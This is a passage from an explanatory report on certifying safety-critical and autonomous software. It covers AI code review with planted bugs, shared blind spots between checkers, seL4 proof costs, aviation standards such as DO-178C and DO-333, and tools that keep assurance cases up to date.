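The aviation program had swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft, which should be 30 and 45 minutes respectively. Claude described the swapped values as the correct rule in all five runs. Asking the same model again rarely changed the result, so five reviews by one model were little more useful than one.

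The evidence that different models share blind spots is weaker than it looks in the table. Claude and Codex missed the same two bugs out of five, but if each had missed two at random, they would have missed the same two one time in ten. Amazon Q also runs on a Claude model. Zietsman describes the results as "directional, not statistically significant".

Zietsman argues more broadly that AI review is circular without a specification, because the reviewer can compare the code only with itself. The experiments don't test the central part of this claim. Zietsman planted the bugs, so the results can't show whether a model tends to miss the mistakes it makes naturally. Other evidence suggests that a model's review of its own work is flawed but far from useless. In *Broken by Default*, models recognised most of their own security flaws while conventional tools missed nearly all of them, so a checker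 that works differently doesn't necessarily add much.

Agreement between models can also reveal a faulty checker. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, three models calculated identical currency figures that contradicted the reference answer, which was wrong because it used a scale factor that wasn't in the specification. In another task, four models agreed on an answer that differed from the reference, but the reference was right. Unanimous disagreement with a checker is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which side is wrong.

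### Checks that miss different faults

Two checkers can miss fewer faults together than independent checkers would if different faults are hard for each. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the Eckhardt–Lee model to cover this case in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*. Suppose again that each checker misses 90% of its hard faults and 1.1% of the rest, but no fault is hard for both. About 0.2% of faults then escape both, compared with 1% for independent checkers and 8% for checkers with the same hard faults.

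The most reliable way to make two tools less likely to miss the same faults is to have them use different methods. Proof and random testing are a good pair. Testing found the faults around CompCert and the ZIP program that the proofs didn't cover, while a proof covers the rare inputs that testing would almost never try. Ten testers who all start the braking car at round distances could miss the mistyped threshold, whereas a solver that checks the inequality would find it at once.

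An outside specification also gives the reviewer something to compare the code with. In one of Zietsman's experiments, comments in the code accidentally stated the industry's conventions, and Zietsman had to remove them because the reviewer was checking the code against them. This checking spoiled the experiment, but it is what an engineer would want from a reviewer. The specification should come from a published rule or a person who knows the field, not from the model that wrote the code.

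A checkable certificate makes the source of the work matter much less. Even if an AI writes both the controller and its proof, and shares every blind spot with the AI that reviews them, the proof checker's kernel will still reject an invalid step. People can then concentrate on the definitions. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes this division of labour for a cryptographic system. Lean exposed an error that people had missed in 30 pages of human-written mathematics. People found errors in Claude's definitions that Lean could not have found, including conditions in the wrong order and attackers that were too weak.

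Using one automated tool to check another doesn't help if every check uses the same wrong description of the road. If a proof, a simulator and a runtime monitor all assume dry-road braking, engineers would learn more from measuring a single stop in the rain than from all three.

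## Has automation shortened the path to an approved system?

Developers can put a vehicle with working software into service only after a regulator, a customer or the company's own safety board accepts the evidence that it is safe. Automation has clearly made software faster to write, but it is much less clear that approval now comes sooner, because much of the remaining work is people agreeing on requirements, running trials and reading evidence.

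### How much faster code speeds up a project

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, with 60 for coding and routine testing and 40 for requirements, track trials and review. If automation makes the first part ten times faster, it takes 6 weeks and the whole project takes 46. The project is then only about 2.2 times faster. In general, if a share s of the schedule becomes k times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

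1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

With s = 0.6, this factor can never exceed 2.5, even if the code appears instantly.

| Change | Coding and testing | Everything else | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 weeks | 40 weeks | 100 weeks | 1 |
| Coding and testing 10 times faster | 6 | 40 | 46 | 2.2 |
| Coding and testing 100 times faster | 0.6 | 40 | 40.6 | 2.5 |
| 10 times faster, but the extra code adds 10 weeks of review | 6 | 50 | 56 | 1.8 |
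| 10 times faster, and everything else takes half as long | 6 | 20 | 26 | 3.8 |

The 60/40 split is invented, and the calculation assumes that review starts only after coding ends. If the two overlap, the project takes less time, but it still can't finish before the review does.

The X-62A's existing safety trips saved approval time as well as coding time, though the aircraft also carried a safety pilot.

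Many autonomous systems never go through formal certification. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2019 survey of developers, mostly in space, aviation and defence. Only 24% of the 41 who answered the question said their system had gone through certification, and some of those had used an internal standard. Automated analysis of models was the least common way of checking autonomous components, at 3%. The survey predates AI coding agents, so it provides a baseline rather than a description of current practice.

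### What a proof costs

The best-documented verification effort is that for the operating-system kernel seL4. Klein et al. (2014) divide the usual figure of 20 person-years for its proof into about 9 for tools and libraries that other projects could reuse and 11 for seL4 itself. Writing the kernel took only 2.2 person-years. Klein et al. estimated that a similar new kernel would need 6 person-years of proof, or 8 including the code, which is about twice the effort of ordinary engineering. Some older accounts give 25 person-years for seL4, but a post on the seL4 mailing list recommends the 2014 figures.

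Claude's proofs about software libraries took a few weeks. The table shows why nobody should divide one figure by the other.

| Proof | What it establishes | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, correctness | The C code behaves as an abstract specification says | 20.5 person-years, including tools |
| seL4, integrity | A program can't change data without permission | 7.4 person-months |
| seL4, confidentiality | A program can't learn data without permission | 40.7 person-months |
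| seL4, compiled code | The compiled kernel matches the C code | About 2 person-years |
| 239 library test programs (Anthropic) | The program exits without crashing on any input under 64 MB | A few weeks |

A kernel that never crashed but let every program read all of memory would satisfy the kind of theorem in the last row but not the seL4 theorems. The units also differ, since person-years measure human work, while "a few weeks" is calendar time for a large amount of computing. The comparison understates Claude's achievement in one respect, because the seL4 team designed its kernel to be easy to verify, whereas Claude worked on libraries whose programmers had not planned for proofs.

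A fairer test would give AI the same theorems that people proved. Two projects from early 2026, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) and *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), apply language models to seL4. The second found that general-purpose reasoning models recognised a seL4 proof but misused one of its specialised commands. It therefore uses a model trained for the task and a conventional program that repairs the model's proposed steps. AI has improved at proof so fast since then that this weakness may already be gone.

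The integrity proof took little effort because the team had already shown that the code follows the abstract specification, a reason unrelated to AI. Any new property the team proved of the much simpler specification automatically held for the code. Klein et al. estimate that proving integrity directly about the code would have taken ten times as long.

The developers of the seL4 kernel compare its cost of $362 per line of code with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard. However, the $362 covers only building the kernel and proving it correct, not the time an outside evaluator would need to accept the result.

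### Replacing tests with proofs in industry

Railway engineers were replacing tests with proofs in the 1990s. Matra Transport used a method called B to develop software for the driverless Line 14 of the Paris Metro, which opened in 1998. Engineers started from a mathematical specification, refined it step by step towards a program and proved each step correct. Software then translated the refined specification into about 86,000 lines of code in the language Ada. The team skipped unit tests, which check each small piece of a program separately, and later testing found no bugs in the proved code.

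Airbus has replaced unit tests with proofs for some of the most safety-critical software on the A380. Aircraft makers also use code generators that meet certification requirements. An engineer draws the control logic as a diagram, and the generator turns it into C that nobody has to review line by line.

These projects show that certifiers will accept automated evidence in place of manual work. They are weaker evidence about speed, because the companies chose methods that suited their products and didn't build the same product both ways to compare them. There appears to be no published experiment in which two teams take the same autonomous vehicle through the same approval, one with automation and one without. A metro train also has a track to itself, so its specification is much simpler than a car's.

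### What aircraft certifiers accept

Aviation has the most detailed rules on automated evidence. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, classifies software by the worst effect its failure could have. Developers must meet 71 objectives if a failure could be catastrophic and 26 if the effect would be minor. The objectives include checking that each requirement leads to code, that each piece of code comes from a requirement, and that the tests exercise every part of the program.

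A supplement, DO-333, lets developers meet some of these objectives by proof instead of by review or testing, under several conditions:

- The specification must be in a language with an exact mathematical meaning.
- Developers must justify the claim that the method is sound, and state and justify every assumption.
- If the proof concerns the source code, they must show that the property also holds for the compiled program.
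- They must still run tests on the real computer.

A proof can also leave unwanted code undetected. For example, a braking controller might provably stop the car in time but also contain a forgotten test function that switches off the headlights. Tests that track which lines have run would draw attention to that function. Developers who replace those tests with proofs must find another way to show that the requirements are complete and that the program does nothing beyond them.

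DO-330 covers software tools. A tool needs qualification (documented evidence that it works as intended) only if developers use it to skip or automate a required step and nobody checks its output. The table shows how the requirements vary for tools used on the most critical software. Level 1 is the strictest and level 5 the least strict.

| Type of tool | Example | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the aircraft's software | A code generator that could write 40 instead of 42 | 1 |
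| It checks the software, and developers also use its result to skip a different step | An analyser that proves no number overflows, so developers leave out their protection against overflow | 4 |
| It checks the software and could only miss an error | A program that runs tests and compares the results | 5 |

Qualifying a large language model at level 1 would be extremely difficult, because developers would need detailed requirements for the model and evidence that it meets them. But they don't have to qualify it if they check everything it writes as thoroughly as they would check a person's work. They could also have the model write both the code and a proof, then qualify only the small program that checks the proof. The standard therefore already allows AI-written software, but developers still have to check it, and that work is part of the 40 weeks in the example above.

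### DARPA's attempts to speed up certification

*DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) states that certification takes more time and money than any other part of developing safety-critical software. The DesCert project was part of ARCOS (Automated Rapid Certification Of Software), a DARPA programme that aimed to help certifiers "determine rapidly that system risk is acceptable". ARCOS divided the work into generating evidence, organising it and building the assurance case. DesCert worked on generating evidence for new software.

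The DesCert team wanted developers to produce the evidence as they designed the software, because fixing a gap that a certifier finds at the end is often too expensive. Engineers write requirements in a precise language, and tools use them to generate tests and the correct answers. A model checker looks for faults in the requirements, and other tools analyse the code. One of them attaches a physical meaning to each number, so it reports an error when a program confuses ground speed with air speed. An ordinary compiler would accept that program because both are just numbers. Another program tracks the state of the evidence as the design changes.

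Shankar and colleagues judge an assurance case by how easily a sceptical reviewer can find its flaws. This measure is useful because a tool that produces ten times as much evidence could slow approval if somebody has to read it all. They demonstrated their approach on a module of ArduCopter, an open-source drone autopilot. The module detects certain failures and recovers from them. The demonstration wasn't an application for approval, so it couldn't measure how much time a certifier would save.

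A later DARPA programme, PROVERS (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems), aims to let developers produce and maintain proofs as part of their normal work, without specialist training. The most relevant result for both programmes would be the time between finishing a system and getting it approved, but no such figure appears to be public.

### Approving a neural network

DO-178C works badly for neural networks. Developers must trace each piece of code to a requirement, but nobody can say which requirement a particular learned weight serves. Measuring how much of the code the tests run doesn't help either. A network's code mostly multiplies and adds, so testing a single image can run nearly every line while showing almost nothing about how the network treats other images.

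The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with what it calls learning assurance. Under its 2024 guidance, developers must show that the training data represent the intended operating conditions, that the network works on data it hasn't seen, and that the installed version behaves like the trained one. The guidance covers networks that assist people or work alongside them, but not networks that keep learning in service. In late 2025, EASA proposed turning this approach into formal specifications.

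In a 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also distinguished between networks that stay fixed after training and those that continue to learn. It planned to start with low-risk uses and extend its rules as experience grew. Neither agency's 2024 document offers a general route to approval for a network that flies a passenger aircraft on its own.

For road vehicles, the UN rules of June 2026 require the manufacturer to have a safety management system, present a safety case, pass tests and monitor its vehicles after launch, but they don't set out how to verify a network. In countries that apply such rules, an authority usually approves each type of vehicle before sale, whereas in the United States manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. A company there may save a lot of time by automating its internal review, but regulators can intervene later,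 as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

### How SACE builds a safety case

Rules that ask for a safety case leave open how to build one. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, set out a method from the University of York in eight stages:

1. Define where and how the system will operate.
2. Identify the scenarios in which its decisions could cause harm.
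3. Specify what safe operation means in those scenarios.
4. Turn this into safety requirements for each level of the design.
5. Justify the design.
6. Find and manage the failures that the design itself could introduce.
7. Plan for situations outside the intended conditions.
8. Verify the system.

Each stage ends with a template for part of the argument. The top claim is that the system is safe enough throughout its working life. The template divides this into one claim about the conditions the system was designed for and another about what happens outside them. Each safety requirement then needs direct evidence, a breakdown into more detailed requirements, or both.

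Much of the difficulty is in the first stage. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose description of the building includes "walls" and "doors". Some sensors can't detect a translucent door, so the description must also mention materials. But an engineer who records every detail ends up with too many combinations to analyse. Simulation and field data can help people judge whether the list of scenarios is complete enough, though Hawkins and colleagues still want a range of experienced people to review it.

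SACE adds work to an existing safety process, so it won't shorten a project directly. It could save time by revealing a missing scenario before the vehicle is built. It assumes that "sufficiently safe" has already been defined. It covers only the work done before the system enters service, so later updates need a separate process.

### What an update invalidates

An update affects only some of the evidence. For example, the general proof for the braking car still holds after many changes that invalidate the accompanying measurements and tests.

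| Change | Still valid | Needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New tyres brake at 4.5 m/s² instead of 5 | General proof | Braking tests, and the 42 m threshold, which rises to about 46.4 m |
| Developers retrain the camera network | General proof, braking tests | The network's accuracy, and the behaviour of the whole car |
| A new compiler | Proofs about the source code | Proofs about the compiled program, and timing measurements |
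| The car moves to a snowy city | General proof | The assumed range of braking rates, and the mix of conditions in the tests |

Retraining a network can change every weight, so a proof about the old network usually doesn't apply to the new one. Some verifiers save time by reusing the case splits that worked for the previous version.

For ordinary code, engineers can often repeat only part of the work. After every change to seL4, a program reruns the proofs and identifies the parts that no longer hold. Klein et al. recorded how much work several changes caused:

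| Change to seL4 | Work to make the change | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New system call that combines existing ones | 1 day | Less than a week or so |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| A new kind of permission for replying to messages | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

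The last change was small, but it broke conditions that the rest of the kernel relied on, and repairing the proof took 17% of the original effort. The size of an update is therefore a poor predictor of the effort needed to verify it again. AI may save the most work on these repairs, since agents can attempt them. Future studies can use the seL4 figures as a baseline for measuring that saving.

### Assurance cases that update themselves

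Even when the proofs are up to date, someone has to put the new results into the assurance case. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that automates this step for software modelled in RoboChart, a diagram language for robots with an exact mathematical meaning. An engineer enters each requirement in a structured form of English. The system translates it into a formal statement, passes it to a suitable model checker or theorem prover, and attaches the result to the right claim.

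The team tried the approach on four robots. For a mail-delivery robot, a model checker examined about 644,000 states to determine how likely the battery was to run out away from a charger. The second, an industrial painting robot, had to avoid sparks that could ignite paint in the air, so one requirement was that the voltage setting drop to zero when the power supply goes off. The third was an underwater vehicle. The model of its safety monitor included real numbers, which the usual model checker couldn't handle, so the team used a theorem prover. The fourth was a robot that unscrews laptop screens.

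The automated translation and updating took less than a second in every case, not counting the proofs. Yan and colleagues estimate that a person needs 5 to 10 minutes to enter each requirement. Without the tool, an engineer would spend 3 to 10 minutes writing the formal statement and another 1 or 2 minutes updating the assurance case.

For 30 requirements, that comes to between 2.5 and 5 hours with the tool and between 2 and 6 hours by hand, so an expert may save no time on the first pass. The tool saves time later if the software changes but the requirements don't, because it updates everything without further human work, while updating 30 claims by hand takes half an hour to an hour each time. It also helps engineers who couldn't write the formal statements themselves. These times are the team's own estimates from small examples, and even the largest saving is small compared with the months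 that trials and reviews can take.

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, present PRISM2GSN, a similar tool for PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. Whenever an engineer saves the file of properties to check, PRISM2GSN runs PRISM and rebuilds the argument, with one claim for each property. Their example is a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. It slows down if radiation passes one threshold and stops if it passes a higher one.

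Engineers still have to link the results from RoboChart by hand. Abeywickrama and colleagues also plan to have monitors reopen a claim when the robot's surroundings no longer match an assumption. After an update, engineers would sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and use estimates of cost and importance to decide which to check first. Both ideas are still proposals. If they work, they could save much more time than automatically redrawing the argument would, because engineers could skip checks that an update doesn't affect.

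### What people still have to judge

A rebuilt argument can be up to date and still be wrong. One of the properties for the nuclear robot is described as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always makes it switch to its cautious mode. The formula is

P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 ∧ sw = 1)],

where rad = 1 means warning-level radiation and sw = 1 means cautious mode. F means "at some point", so the formula requires only that the two certainly occur together at least once. A robot that ignored the first warning and reacted to the second would satisfy it. A robot that never met any radiation would fail, although it had done nothing wrong. The tool would faithfully update the result after every change, and only someone who compared the formula with its description would notice the problem.

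The mail robot's battery requirement needs a similar check. The team set a limit of 50% on the chance that the battery runs out at a position without a charger, and tested eight positions separately, all of which passed. But all eight would still pass if the robot were certain to run out of power at one of them, with an equal chance of 12.5% at each. Somebody has to decide whether the limit should apply to each position or to the whole journey, and whether 50% is acceptable.

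For the underwater vehicle, the main danger was a collision with equipment on the seabed. The theorem prover showed that the safety monitor can never deadlock, meaning it always has a next step. But a monitor that never deadlocks could still react too late to prevent a collision, so a reviewer has to notice that the evidence supports only part of the claim.

People can miss such gaps too, even in an assurance case they wrote themselves. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked near a duct that carried air at 470°C. The aircraft's safety case had been completed two years earlier, and the official investigation concluded that a proper one would have prevented the loss. Shankar and colleagues argue that the safety case drew attention away from the simple requirement that fuel must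 never come near anything hot enough to ignite it.
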